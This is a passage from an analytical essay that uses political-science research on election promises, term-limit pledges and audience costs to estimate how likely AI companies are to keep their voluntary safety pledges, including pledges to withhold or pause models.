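This gives a rough sense of what happens to proposals when the parties making them don't control the government. Subtracting Germany's 45% from the overall 59% doesn't show that being in office adds only 14 points, because the two figures cover different countries. Even within one country, the difference wouldn't show how much making the promise mattered. Opposition programs contain many ideas that the government campaigned against, while a governing party's program contains mostly ideas that it supports and might have pursued without writing them down.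 Measuring the effect of a promise would require knowing what the same party would have done without making it, which fulfillment rates don't show.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the reader wants to know. A fulfillment rate is reasonable evidence for someone predicting whether a company will publish a report in March, who can count a report that the company would have published anyway. It is weak evidence for a legislator deciding whether voluntary pledges make a law unnecessary, who must answer the harder question of how much the pledges change the company's behavior.

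### Whether high rates reflect easy promises

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a related problem about international treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and if they mostly sign ones that require little of them, they will comply without any enforcement. Their good record would then be weak evidence of how they would behave under more demanding treaties. The paper was a reply to scholars who had observed that states generally comply with their treaties even though violators rarely face punishment, and had concluded that enforcement isn't very important.

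The argument depends on a treaty's depth, which is how far the treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise. A state gains little by violating a shallow treaty. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore can't show that states would comply with deep ones without enforcement.

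A company's overall rate of keeping pledges could be much higher than its rate for costly ones. For example, a company might make 100 pledges, 80 of which describe work it had already planned. It keeps 76 of those, but only 4 of the 20 that would be costly. Its overall rate is 80%, but its rate for costly pledges is 20%. If the pledge the reader is assessing is a costly one, the 80% figure greatly overstates the chance that the company will keep it.

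Thomson and colleagues respond to a similar concern, that parties adjust their promises to the obstacles they expect. They argue that parties have good reasons to make promises they know they may not keep. An ambitious pledge leaves room to compromise in later negotiations, and it shows key supporters that the party is committed to them. Small parties that will never govern alone don't write more modest programs than large ones. The regular Republican pledge of a constitutional amendment on abortion is another example of a promise that a party knows it may not keep.

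Their results support this reply. Fulfillment rates differ with whether a party shares power and with the state of the economy, so parties can't be fully adjusting their promises to their circumstances. If they adjusted accurately, those expecting to share power or face a weak economy would promise less, and all parties would end up with about the same fulfillment rate.

Thomson and Schneider (2026) reach a similar conclusion about parties in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, which examines thousands of promises in twelve democracies over more than four decades. They argue that voters in more integrated economies expect the government to protect them from shocks, and that parties respond with promises they often can't keep. One of their main examples is the Conservatives' repeated pledge on net migration, which EU rules on free movement and employers' demand for workers made hard to keep from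 the start.

Experts on the presidency describe a similar incentive. John Pitney, a politics professor, told Jacobson and Putterman that presidential candidates "almost always exaggerate" what they can accomplish. In the same article, the political scientist James Curry said that candidates who promise nothing big won't excite voters.

Some evidence suggests that ambitious commitments can do better than modest ones. After a 2016 summit on corruption in London, the anti-corruption organization Transparency International tracked a selection of governments' promises in 27 countries and found that governments were most likely to have acted on the ambitious ones. This support is limited because acting on a commitment is a much lower standard than fulfilling it.

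These replies are a fairly convincing answer to the charge that parties promise only what they can easily deliver. They are less convincing on depth, because a pledge can be hard to get through a legislature and still be what the party already wanted to do. This is hardly a criticism of a party, since voters presumably elected it to pursue its program, but a record of keeping such pledges offers little evidence about pledges of self-restraint.

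The objection by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom is therefore stronger for companies than for parties. One way to apply it is to check what the company did before it made the pledge and what rivals without such a pledge do now. If the company already published a report with every major model, it will probably keep a promise to continue, but the promise changes little. If no company has ever done what the pledge requires, the starting rate deserves much less weight.

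Thomson and Schneider recommend that parties "promise less and keep more". This is sensible advice for rebuilding trust, but a party or company could raise its fulfillment rate just by dropping its difficult promises, so a rising rate is good news only if the promises haven't become easier.

### A range to carry forward

For an ordinary pledge to do something new, 56% is a reasonable central estimate of the chance of at least partial fulfillment, and a reasonable range is roughly 45% (close to Trump's first-term rate) to 75% (close to Obama's). In Mellon's study, 21 points equals 1.3 standard deviations of the rates typically found in comparative studies, so one standard deviation is about 16 points. As a rough check, going one standard deviation either side of 56% gives a similar range of 40% to 72%.

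For a reader who counts only fully kept promises, a range of 25% to 50% seems more appropriate. It matches the spread among the three presidents, though it may be somewhat pessimistic given the German figures. Neither range is a statistical confidence interval, and some governments fall well outside them, including the British and Swedish single-party governments with rates above 85%.

These ranges are only a starting point because they combine pledges made under very different conditions, and because they come mostly from promises to do something rather than to refrain from it. Biden broke a promise to refrain when he pardoned his son Hunter after pledging to prevent the White House from interfering in federal investigations and prosecutions. Neither Congress nor a foreign government prevented him from keeping that promise, which required only that he not use a power he had. One case can't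 establish a rate for pledges of self-restraint, but it is a reason not to give a promise to withhold a finished model the same 56% as a promise to publish a report about it.

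## Adjusting for the conditions that predict follow-through

The 56% starting rate covers governments in which one party held every ministry and governments that had to bargain with partners over each bill, in booms and in recessions. Thomson and colleagues estimated how much such conditions matter by fitting statistical models to 7,059 of the governing parties' pledges of change. The models give each condition's effect as an odds ratio, with the other conditions held constant.

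### Reading an odds ratio

Odds are the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, and an odds ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies them. For example, the ratio for governing in a majority coalition, compared with governing alone with a majority, is 0.34. Suppose a party governing alone would have an 86% chance of keeping a pledge, which is the British rate. Its chance in a coalition would be:

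- **Odds when governing alone:** 86 ÷ 14 = 6.14
- **Odds in a coalition:** 6.14 × 0.34 = 2.09
- **Chance in a coalition:** 2.09 ÷ (1 + 2.09) = 68%

The manuscript's text describes an odds ratio of 0.34 as 76% lower odds. This looks like a slip for 66%, because 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 and the coefficient in the manuscript's table (−1.09) also converts to 0.34.

A 66% fall in the odds is not a 66% fall in the chance. In this example, the chance drops by 18 percentage points. If the party's chance had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would lower it to 25%.

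Applying 0.34 directly to the 56% starting rate would be a mistake, because more than half of the pledges in the models already came from coalitions. As a rough illustration, an overall rate of 56% fits about 71% for parties governing alone and about 45% for parties in coalitions. The starting rate therefore needs adjusting only where a company's situation differs from the average. Multiplying all the ratios together would also count some effects twice. For instance, a party that governs alone always holds the post of prime minister or president, so those two advantages overlap.

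### Who has to agree

Parties in coalitions keep fewer pledges because a partner can refuse to support a measure or insist on changing it. Labour and the Liberals made conflicting promises on welfare before the 1994 Dutch election, then joined the same government. Labour partly kept its promise to raise payments in line with private-sector wages, and the Liberals did not keep their promise to freeze them.

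Sharing the executive seems to matter more than lacking a legislative majority. Single-party minority governments kept their promises at least as well as single-party majority governments, even though they needed other parties' votes to pass bills.

For an AI company, the counterpart is the number of people who must consent before it can keep a promise. A laboratory inside a larger corporation may need the parent company to approve spending on a safety project, and a company that rents computing power may need its supplier's help to improve security. The comparison holds fairly well for promises to do something, because a company that can act alone has fewer ways to fail.

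The effect probably reverses for promises to hold back. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy changes less when more actors can veto a change. A promise not to release a model is a promise not to change something, so each additional person who can block a release makes the promise harder to break. A chief executive with sole control could abandon it suddenly. The election data don't settle whether this is right. The fulfillment rate for pledges to keep the status quo, the closest equivalent, differed little between types of government.

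**The chief executive.** Within a coalition, the party that holds the post of prime minister or chancellor is more likely to keep its pledges than its partners are. Holding the post raises the odds of fulfillment by 85% in the model of all governments and by 59% in a model of coalitions only. At the lower figure, a junior partner with a 50% chance of keeping a pledge would have a 61% chance if it held the post. Prime ministers' parties usually lead the talks that form the government, and in some countries a prime minister can turn a vote on a bill into a vote on the government's survival. Thomson and colleagues caution that the advantage isn't always large, and the rates for senior and junior partners overlap considerably.

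Every company has a chief executive, so the relevant condition is whether that person wants the company to keep the pledge. A promise that the chief executive announced and keeps repeating probably has better prospects than one that a policy team negotiated with a government. The comparison with prime ministers is only moderately good, because a prime minister's party chose its own pledges, whereas a chief executive may have signed one mainly to satisfy other people.

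Controlling the ministry responsible for a pledge had no clear effect on whether a party fulfilled it. One well-known model of coalition government predicts a strong effect, because it assumes that ministers largely control policy in their own areas. The result fits better with accounts in which the cabinet agrees on compromises and ministers have to follow them. But the estimate is imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible. The odds ratio is 1.15, and its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.6.

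Putting a respected researcher in charge of safety is a little like giving a party the relevant ministry. The appointment may not help much if the rest of the leadership has chosen a different course. The comparison fails if the head of safety can block a release alone, because a minister who runs one department can't veto the whole government's decisions.

**Ideological range.** The distance between a coalition's most left-wing and most right-wing members also had no clear effect. Thomson and colleagues had been unsure what to expect, because parties that are far apart have more to disagree about but also tend to campaign on different issues, so each may get what it cares about most.

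A company whose staff disagree sharply about AI risk could keep many of its safety pledges for the same reason. The commercial side may not object to a bug bounty, and the safety side may not object to a new subscription plan. But the two sides want incompatible things when the company is deciding whether to release a particular model, so the null result for coalitions is little reassurance in that case.

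**Agreement with another party.** A coalition party's odds of keeping a pledge nearly double (odds ratio 1.95) if another governing party made the same or a similar pledge. The partner then has no reason to block the measure. Part of the effect may come from the kind of pledge, because parties are more likely to agree on proposals that are popular or easy.

Joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments are a weak counterpart to promises shared by coalition parties. A single law fulfills both parties' promise of the same tax cut, but sixteen companies that promise to test their models each have to test their own. Agreement within one company is a better match. Commercial staff want to protect model weights because a thief could sell the product, and safety staff because a thief could strip out the safeguards. A pledge that serves both groups is more likely to survive a budget dispute.

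Pledges from parties that wrote a joint program before the election had two to three times the odds of fulfillment in the main models. Only six of the 54 campaigns involved such programs, and the effect is no longer statistically significant when the model covers only coalitions. The finding is still a modest reason to ask whether the engineers and product managers who must carry out a company's pledge agreed to it before the company published it.

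### Money, time and experience

Economic growth brings in tax revenue, which helps a government pay for what it promised. Each additional percentage point of average growth multiplied the odds that a promise was fulfilled by 1.12. Two extra points would raise a 56% chance to about 61%. The effect is not consistent, and it disappears among single-party governments.

Strong revenue should likewise help an AI company keep any pledge that needs a budget, such as hiring evaluators or using computing time for tests. Its effect on a promise to delay a model is unclear. A rich company can better afford to wait, but it is probably rich because customers want its models, so it would also lose more revenue by waiting.

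Governments are also more likely to fulfill their pledges when they have more time. Each additional year in office multiplied the odds of fulfillment by between 1.33 and 1.44, depending on the model. Even so, Canada's Liberal minority government of 2004–06, which lasted just over a year, at least partially fulfilled 72% of its pledges.

Election promises are a good comparison for a company's promise to build or publish something, and a reader can ask whether the deadline leaves enough time for the work. But more time makes a promise not to do something harder to keep, because each year brings another opportunity to break it. If a company has a 90% chance of keeping such a promise in any one year, its chance of keeping it for four years in a row is only about 66%.

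Parties that had never governed had about half the odds of keeping a pledge that incumbents had. If an incumbent had a 60% chance, an inexperienced party would have a 43% chance. One explanation is that parties that don't expect to govern have less reason to work out how they would keep their promises. Two of the Austrian coalitions in the study included the far-right Freedom Party, which had little experience of national government. Its internal disputes ended the first of those coalitions early. Opposition parties that had governed before were not clearly different from incumbents.

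Experience is one of the better comparisons between election promises and safety pledges. A company that has tested several models for dangerous capabilities knows how long the tests take and what they cost, while a company that signs the same pledge without having run such a test may be promising more than it realizes. The relevant experience is with the particular task, so even a large, long-established technology company can lack it.

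The number of pledges a party made had no clear effect, so a long list of commitments isn't a warning sign in itself. Federalism, a second legislative chamber and membership in the European Union didn't make a clear difference either.

### Outside economic pressure

Most of these conditions concern a government's own composition and resources, but people and events outside the government can also make a promise harder to keep. Schneider and Thomson's *Globalization and Promissory Representation* examined 7,770 pledges by governing parties in the same twelve countries and found that parties kept fewer pledges where the national economy was more exposed to the world economy.

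The index used to measure exposure combines trade and investment flows with the rules governing them. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure multiplied the odds of fulfillment by 0.61. The estimated chance of fulfillment was 68% at one standard deviation below average exposure and 48% at one standard deviation above it. Applying the 0.61 ratio twice would lower 68% to 44%, so the published figures don't quite match, but the effect is large either way.

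Schneider and Thomson suggest that exposure works in three ways. It makes the economy harder to predict, so a party may promise something that a downturn abroad later makes unaffordable. International agreements may forbid what the party promised, and this may not be clear until the government tries to do it. Businesses that depend on open markets also lobby against measures that would hurt them, and can threaten to move operations abroad.

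The paper's detailed case is the British Conservatives' 2010 promise to cut net migration (arrivals minus departures) to below 100,000 a year. Britain was then the fifth most globalized country in the world. Net migration fell somewhat after the election, began to rise after 2012, and had reached about 336,000 by the 2015 election.

EU rules on free movement were only part of the obstacle, because most migrants came from outside the EU. Employers resisted limits on non-EU migration. Banks warned that they would create jobs overseas if they couldn't bring in staff, and the Japanese embassy warned that Japanese companies might withdraw from Britain. After India objected during trade talks, the government shelved plans to restrict transfers of staff within multinational companies. Thomson and Schneider add that global shocks also helped keep migration high.

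Coalition bargaining with the Liberal Democrats, who were more favorable to immigration, does not fully explain the failure, because the Conservatives kept missing the target after 2015, when they governed alone.

Competition between AI companies resembles this kind of pressure more than it resembles coalition bargaining. A coalition partner takes part in the decision, wants the government to survive, and may give way on one issue in return for something else. A rival company has no such stake and may gain customers if the company that made the pledge delays its model. This pressure can exist even if nobody opposes the pledge, because customers may buy the better model, much as a manufacturer may build its factory where the rules are lighter. A company could therefore abandon a safety pledge that all its leaders wanted to keep.

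Outside pressure threatens some promises more than others. In the six countries with detailed data on types of pledge, Schneider and Thomson found no clear effect of globalization on whether parties kept 422 pledges to cut taxes or programs. But parties in economies more exposed to globalization were less likely to keep pledges to expand programs or raise taxes, and less likely to keep other pledges, most of which concerned rules and regulations. Investors generally have little reason to resist a tax cut. Safety pledges probably divide in a similar way. Competition may even encourage a company to protect its model weights, since that also protects its investors' money, but it makes a promise to delay a finished model harder to keep because the delay gives up revenue.

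Globalization also had no clear effect on the number of pledges in 160 election programs, so parties in exposed economies did not appear to protect themselves by promising less. That is some reason to doubt that AI companies will promise only what competition allows them to deliver.

There are two main reasons for caution. First, the study is observational, and exposed countries differ from sheltered ones in other ways. The least exposed cases include the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, while the most exposed include Ireland in the late 1990s and 2000s. Schneider and Thomson control for many differences, including the type of government and economic growth, but can't control for all of them. Second, a government under pressure usually fails to deliver a policy, whereas a company under pressure may be able to keep its promise if it accepts the consequences. The direction of the effect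 therefore seems more likely than the 0.61 ratio to apply to companies.

### Promises of self-restraint

US legislators' promises to limit their own time in office are a closer match for a company's promise to withhold a model. Many candidates made such pledges in the 1990s, when term limits were popular. Passing a law requires the cooperation of hundreds of colleagues, but, as Roll Call's *Promises to Keep* (2005) observed, leaving Congress on time is entirely within the member's power.

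Roll Call reported that 21 members had kept their term-limit pledges, and that 20 had broken theirs since 2000. If the two figures cover the same period, 51% kept their pledges (21 of 41). PR Watch's *Remember Those Term-Limit Pledges?* found that slightly more than half of the members whose pledges came due in the first ten years after the 1994 election honored them. But ten more pledges came due in 2006, and all ten members ran again. If none of those ten were already in Roll Call's count, the rate falls to 41% (21 of 51).

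*Republican Revolutionaries and Tea Party Patriots* (Larson, 2012) cites a third, much lower count from a 2009 magazine article, which reported that 68 of 73 lawmakers broke their pledges. That would mean only five, or 7%, kept them, which is hard to reconcile with Roll Call's 21. The 2009 count may have left out many members who had kept their promise and were no longer in Congress, but this is only a guess. Roll Call's figures seem more plausible, but the counts differ too much to treat 41% or 51% as precise.

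A term-limit pledge is either kept or broken, so it should be compared with the share of promises that recent presidents fully kept, which ranges from 25% to 50%. By Roll Call's count, the legislators kept their pledges at about the same rate as the best of those presidents. That isn't very impressive, because these legislators could keep their pledges without anyone's help, while presidents often need Congress to act. Some of those who left on time may have wanted to leave anyway.

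The legislators who wavered usually cited what they would give up. George Nethercutt, a Washington State Republican, defeated the Speaker of the House in 1994 after promising to serve only three terms. Six years later he broke the promise, arguing that his seniority and experience were too important to lose, according to Townhall's *Mrs. Term Limits Stays on Top of the Swamp* (2018). He gave up little when he made the pledge, and it may have helped him win, but by the time it came due he had something valuable to lose. A company that promises to withhold a dangerous model before it has built one is in much the same position.

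Scott McInnis, a Republican from Colorado, gave the reason that applies best to competing companies. In 1992, when he expected every state to adopt term limits, he promised to serve only six years. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down state limits on congressional terms. McInnis told the Los Angeles Times, in *Incumbents Balk at Self-Imposed Checkout Times*, that giving up his seniority would hurt his district "if nobody else lives by those rules". Colorado would have to compete with California for water with a less senior delegation. AI companies have made similar arguments about rivals that don't restrain themselves.

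The argument has some force. *Oops Term Limit Pledge Maybe I Was Wrong*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that supports term limits, accepted that Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat who broke his pledge, could do more for his district by staying. It gave this as a reason to limit everyone's terms at once, because no district would then lose influence relative to the others. But McInnis did not say, when he made his promise, that it depended on what other states did. A reader should therefore check whether a company stated such a condition at the start or added it only when the pledge became hard to keep.

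Gaining seniority didn't always lead politicians to break their term-limit pledges. Tillie Fowler, a Florida Republican, admitted in 1999 that her new leadership post had given her second thoughts about her promise to leave after four terms. By 2000 she was the fifth-ranking Republican in the House, but she still left on time, according to Reason (2005). More recently, The Badger Herald reported that Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had won a third term after pledging to serve only two.

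*The Politics of Self-Imposed Term Limits*, published in July 2026, presents a mathematical model of candidates who pledge to step down. In the model, these pledges are credible under some conditions even though nothing binds the candidates, but under others they hold only if candidates have some way of committing themselves. For an AI company's safety pledge, this means asking whether the company would still want to hold back when the time came and, if not, what would make it keep its word.

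George H. W. Bush's promise of "no new taxes" was a promise of self-restraint that came under outside pressure. Schneider and Thomson explain that Bush made it assuming the high growth of the 1980s would continue, and broke it after the 1990 recession enlarged the budget deficit. They say the recession forced him to break it, which seems too strong. Bush could have refused to sign a tax increase, although that would have made it harder to reduce the deficit. A company that releases a model because a rival has caught up similarly has a real reason to break its promise but still has a choice.

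The Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform asks candidates to sign, is a written promise to oppose tax increases. A legislator can keep it without anyone else's help by voting no. But most signers probably oppose higher taxes anyway, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that they can resist something they want. Term-limit pledges are a harder test because the people who made them often came to want another term.

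It seems reasonable to start with a 40% to 50% chance that a company will keep a promise to hold back, then adjust for how strong the competition is and what binds the company. Larson cites a much lower count, so even that starting estimate should be treated as tentative.

### The predictors side by side

The columns on companies are inferences from the political evidence, because the election studies didn't include any companies.

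| Condition | Effect on political pledges | Company's promise to act | Company's promise to hold back | Strength of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control | Raises fulfillment | Raises | Probably lowers | Fair for action, untested for restraint |
| Holding the chief executive post | Raises | Raises if the chief executive wants the pledge kept | Same | Moderate |
| Holding the relevant ministry | No clear effect | Probably little | Raises if the head of safety has a veto | Moderate |
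| Wide ideological range | No clear effect | Probably little | May lower | Weak |
| Another party made the same pledge | Raises | Raises if groups inside the company agree | May raise if rivals also hold back | Moderate within a company, weak between companies |
| Pledge to keep the status quo | About 89% kept | Raises only if keeping it takes no work | Less reliable than for parties | Weak |
| More money | Raises, but not consistently | Raises | Unclear | Moderate |
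| More time | Raises | Raises | Lowers | Good for action, reversed for restraint |
| Experience | Raises | Raises | Unclear | Good for action |
| Outside economic pressure | Lowers | Lowers if the pledge is costly | Lowers | Good on direction, weak on size |
| Self-restraint | About 41% to 51% of term-limit pledges kept, with one count at 7% | Not applicable | Start at 40% to 50% | Good, but from few cases |

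## Asking who would punish a broken pledge

A promise to hold back is hardest to keep when keeping it means giving up something valuable. It is more likely to be kept if breaking it would also bring a loss. The law can impose that loss, and so can the people who heard the promise, by buying from a rival, resigning or refusing to believe the next promise. A loss imposed by the people who heard the promise is called an audience cost.

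Political scientists developed this idea to explain threats of war. Like a government that threatens to fight, a company that pledges to withhold a model has to convince others that it will do something it may prefer not to do when the time comes.

### How an audience can make a commitment believable

The standard model comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994). Two leaders confront each other in a crisis, and each decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

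Suppose a leader values a disputed territory at 6 and expects to lose 10 by taking it by force. Fighting is then worth −4 and backing down is worth 0, so the leader would back down. Now suppose the leader has publicly threatened to fight, and voters would punish a retreat with a loss of 5. Backing down is now worth −5, which is worse than −4, so the leader would fight. The threat is now believable, even though war is no more attractive than before. If voters would impose a loss of only 3, the leader would still back down, and an opponent who knew this could ignore the threat.

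A public threat also gives the opponent some evidence of resolve, because leaders who don't intend to fight will hesitate to make a threat they would be punished at home for abandoning. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states, because democratic leaders face stronger domestic audiences.

Likewise, announcing a safety pledge doesn't make safety tests cheaper or a delay less damaging to the company. It makes the company's intention more believable only if the company knows in advance that somebody would punish it for breaking the pledge. Publicity isn't enough if the audience can't tell that the company has broken the pledge, or doesn't much mind.

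### What the experiments found

Audience costs are hard to find in historical crises. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing avoid bluffing, so the penalty seldom appears in the record. In 2007 Michael Tomz, who later worked on the ambiguity experiments described above, got around this problem with a survey experiment.

Tomz's respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to intervene, the invasion continued, and the president did nothing. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president made the empty threat. The United States didn't fight in either version, so the difference measures the effect of making a threat and not following through. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the American interests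 at stake, to check whether the result depended on the scenario.

In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz told some respondents that the president had backed down after receiving new information that intervention was not in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval was 39% for this president and 33% for one who had stayed out from the beginning. The usual penalty for backing down had disappeared. The six-point difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that people reward a well-explained reversal.

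These experiments tested threats to act. A company's promise not to release a model is closer to a president's promise to stay out of a war, which Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They recruited 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014 and randomly assigned them to six groups.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
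| Would send forces if the attack continued | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send forces if the attack continued | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would send forces if the attack continued | Sent forces | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent forces, citing new information | 51% |

The empty threat made the president 22 points less popular, compared with 12 points for the broken promise to stay out. The excuse of new information helped in both cases. With it, the president who abandoned a threat was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat. The president who broke a promise to stay out was only 2 points less popular than one who had threatened to fight and fought, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

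This seems discouraging for self-restraint pledges, since people punished a broken promise of restraint less than an empty threat and largely forgave it when the president gave a reason. One explanation Levy and colleagues suggest is that the president's threat stated exactly what would trigger it, while respondents may have understood the promise to stay out as meaning "for now". A pause pledge is a promise of restraint that does state its trigger, so if the trigger is clear, people might react to a breach more as they did to the empty threat. No experiment in this group tested such a promise.

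The excuse was also unusually good, because respondents read as fact that the president had new information and that the experts agreed. A company has to make this claim itself, and its critics can dispute it. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty. The experiment *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) also found that a president could reduce the penalty by presenting a retreat as being in the national interest, even among political opponents.

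Readers can therefore ask what excuse the company would have for breaking the pledge when it falls due. If any release by a rival would provide one, the penalty would probably be small. A pledge that lists in advance which events would free the company from it leaves less room for improvised excuses.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the penalty

The experiments may exaggerate how much people care about consistency. In Tomz's comparison, the president who backed down had also made a threat, which some respondents may have disliked in itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) used an experiment to separate disapproval of the threat, which they call a "belligerence cost", from disapproval of saying one thing and doing another. Their results suggest that earlier experiments may have overestimated disapproval of inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two reactions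 depends heavily on who the leader's supporters are.

People can likewise object to a company's pledge, to the company breaking it, or to both. After Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He thought that the old policy was unworkable and should never have been published, and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking its promises. A poll that asked only whether people approved of the rewrite couldn't have captured this view.

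Researchers also disagree about why audiences punish leaders who back down. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues that leaders lose approval largely because backing down makes them look incompetent. Levy and colleagues found that competence played a more limited and uneven role, while worries that nobody would believe the country's future promises were prominent. If audiences mainly punish incompetence, a company can escape punishment by persuading them that its reversal was shrewd, but even a shrewd reversal may damage trust if they mainly worry about future promises.

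Historical cases raise the most serious doubts. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Citizens cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. In these crises, no public that opposed fighting punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to fight.

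Leaders also avoided clear commitments. The Eisenhower administration, for instance, spoke of responding to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". A leader who leaves room for interpretation can later say that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, or that a token gesture fulfilled it. AI companies have similar room when their pledges use phrases like "as appropriate" or let them judge for themselves whether a danger threshold has been reached.

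Snyder and Borghard's result could also be explained by leaders fearing audience costs so much that they rarely risk them, and the history alone can't settle this. The history is still compatible with the experiments, because survey respondents see a plain contradiction between words and deeds, which real leaders take care to avoid. Most safety pledges seem closer to the historical cases, since the wording is loose, people dispute whether a breach occurred, and much of the audience cares more about something else.

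### How voters respond to kept and broken pledges

Elections test whether people act on their disapproval. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* (Matthieß, 2020) compared the share of pledges that governing parties kept with their results at the next election, using 69 elections in 14 countries between 1977 and 2015. Governing parties usually lose votes, but those that kept more pledges lost fewer. The model predicts a loss of 7% for a party that kept half its pledges and 2% for one that kept 80%. These figures appear to be percentage points, since Matthieß measured changes in vote share.

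This works out to one percentage point of vote share for every six percentage points of pledges fulfilled. A party with 100 pledges that broke five more would lose less than one point. That could decide a close election, but it is a weak deterrent to breaking any single pledge. This is an average, though, and the effect may differ greatly between famous and obscure promises.

The study is observational. Matthieß controlled for unemployment and inflation, but governments that break many pledges may be unpopular for other reasons. In earlier research, laboratory experiments found that voters punish broken promises, but studies of single economic pledges in particular countries found no effect.

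In *Retrospective Pledge Voting and Political Accountability*, Matthieß (2024) gives more direct evidence about the breach itself. In one German experiment, all participants read about a fictional party that cut education spending, but only some learned that the cut broke an election pledge. Those who learned this supported the party less. A second experiment, with real parties and promises, had a similar but less clear result. In surveys covering 17 elections in six countries, parents, pensioners and students were more likely to turn against a governing party that had broken promises made to them.

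If that pattern carries over to companies, the strongest reaction should come from people who relied on a pledge, such as employees who took a job because of it. Few customers will feel personally affected when a company skips a test.

Breaking a pledge also seems to hurt a party's standing more than keeping one helps it. In *Asymmetric Accountability*, Naurin, Soroka and Markwat (2019) ran two online experiments with real Swedish election pledges, one with 13,000 respondents near the start of a government's term and one with 10,000 midway through. Broken pledges often affected people's evaluations of the government more than fulfilled ones. Keeping a pledge could even lower support, presumably among people who had disliked it. A company may therefore get little credit for publishing its reports on time for years and a lot of criticism for missing one.

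But Niels Markwat concludes in the dissertation *Pledge-based accountability* that while most voters find it important that governments don't break their promises, they find it even more important that decisions match their own preferences. In a separate experiment by Markwat, people chose between alternatives, and their agreement with a policy mattered considerably more than whether it fulfilled a pledge. Snyder and Borghard found something similar in international crises, which makes the conclusion more convincing because the two kinds of evidence are quite different.

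Voters can only punish a breach they recognize. In *Citizens’ Evaluations of Pledge Fulfillment in Six Countries*, Thomson, Pétry and colleagues compared survey answers about 36 pledges with what governments had done, and found that people were right 62% of the time on average. They did better if they knew more about politics or if the media had covered the pledge heavily. Supporters of the governing party tended to assume it had kept its word, so they were often right about kept pledges and wrong about broken ones.

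People would probably be less accurate at judging whether safety pledges had been kept. Citizens can see for themselves when a tax changes or a new benefit starts, and journalists cover national politics every day. Few people outside an AI company can tell whether it ran a particular test unless it publishes the result or an employee tells them.

### When breaking a pledge pays

These findings suggest a simple condition. A company is likely to break a pledge when:

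**gain from breaking it > chance of detection × penalty**

When there are several audiences, the reader can work out the right-hand side for each and add the results. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a promised round of tests. The figures in this table are invented and assume, for simplicity, that investors are indifferent. The last column shows what happens if press coverage raises every audience's chance of finding out to 90%.

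| Audience | Chance of finding out | Penalty | Expected penalty | Expected penalty with press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | $45 million |
| Staff | 90% | $40 million | $36 million | $36 million |
| Governments | 30% | $60 million | $18 million | $54 million |
| Total | | | $64 million | $135 million |

Without coverage, the company expects to lose $64 million and gain $100 million by breaking the pledge, so breaking it pays. Coverage raises the expected loss above the gain, so breaking the pledge no longer pays. But if the company also has an excuse that halves every penalty, the expected loss falls to about $68 million and breaking the pledge pays again.

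Real companies don't calculate this neatly. Some executives will keep a promise because they think they should, and others will break one because they underestimate the chance of getting caught. The gain from breaking a promise also tends to come quickly, while a loss of trust may take years to matter. The condition is still useful because it separates the chance of detection from the punishment that follows. A company that openly amends a pledge, for example, makes detection almost certain but may reduce the penalty. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing its change in advance, which he considered better than silently breaking the commitments later. He still insisted that the company had broken promises.

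### What each audience can see and withdraw

**Customers** see a model's performance, its price and whatever the company publishes about safety. They can cancel subscriptions or move to a rival, but the research on voters suggests that many would forgive a breach that brought them a better model sooner. Moving also achieves little if the rivals have weakened their pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to a panel of outside reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at danger thresholds.

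A company's revenue after it breaks a pledge is weak evidence of whether customers cared. Suppose a company with annual sales of $10 billion would have doubled them if it had kept its pledge. It breaks the pledge, some customers leave, and sales reach $19 billion. The breach has cost it $1 billion, but an observer sees 90% growth and concludes that nobody minded. If sales had fallen, the cause might have been a rival's new model. Revenue can also rise because of the breach, if the company got its product to market earlier by skipping tests it had promised. That increase is part of the gain from breaking the pledge and doesn't show that customers approved.

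Better evidence would come from customers who said they left because of the reversal, or from surveys of the same customers before and after it. General opinion polls about AI, like revenue, are weaker evidence because people's views of AI can change for many reasons unrelated to a particular pledge.

**Staff** usually know best what a company does. They can object internally, talk to journalists or regulators, or leave, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. Amodei's account of recruits choosing Anthropic for its responsible practices implies that a company could lose staff by abandoning such practices. Staff should therefore pose the greatest threat to a company that breaks a safety pledge.

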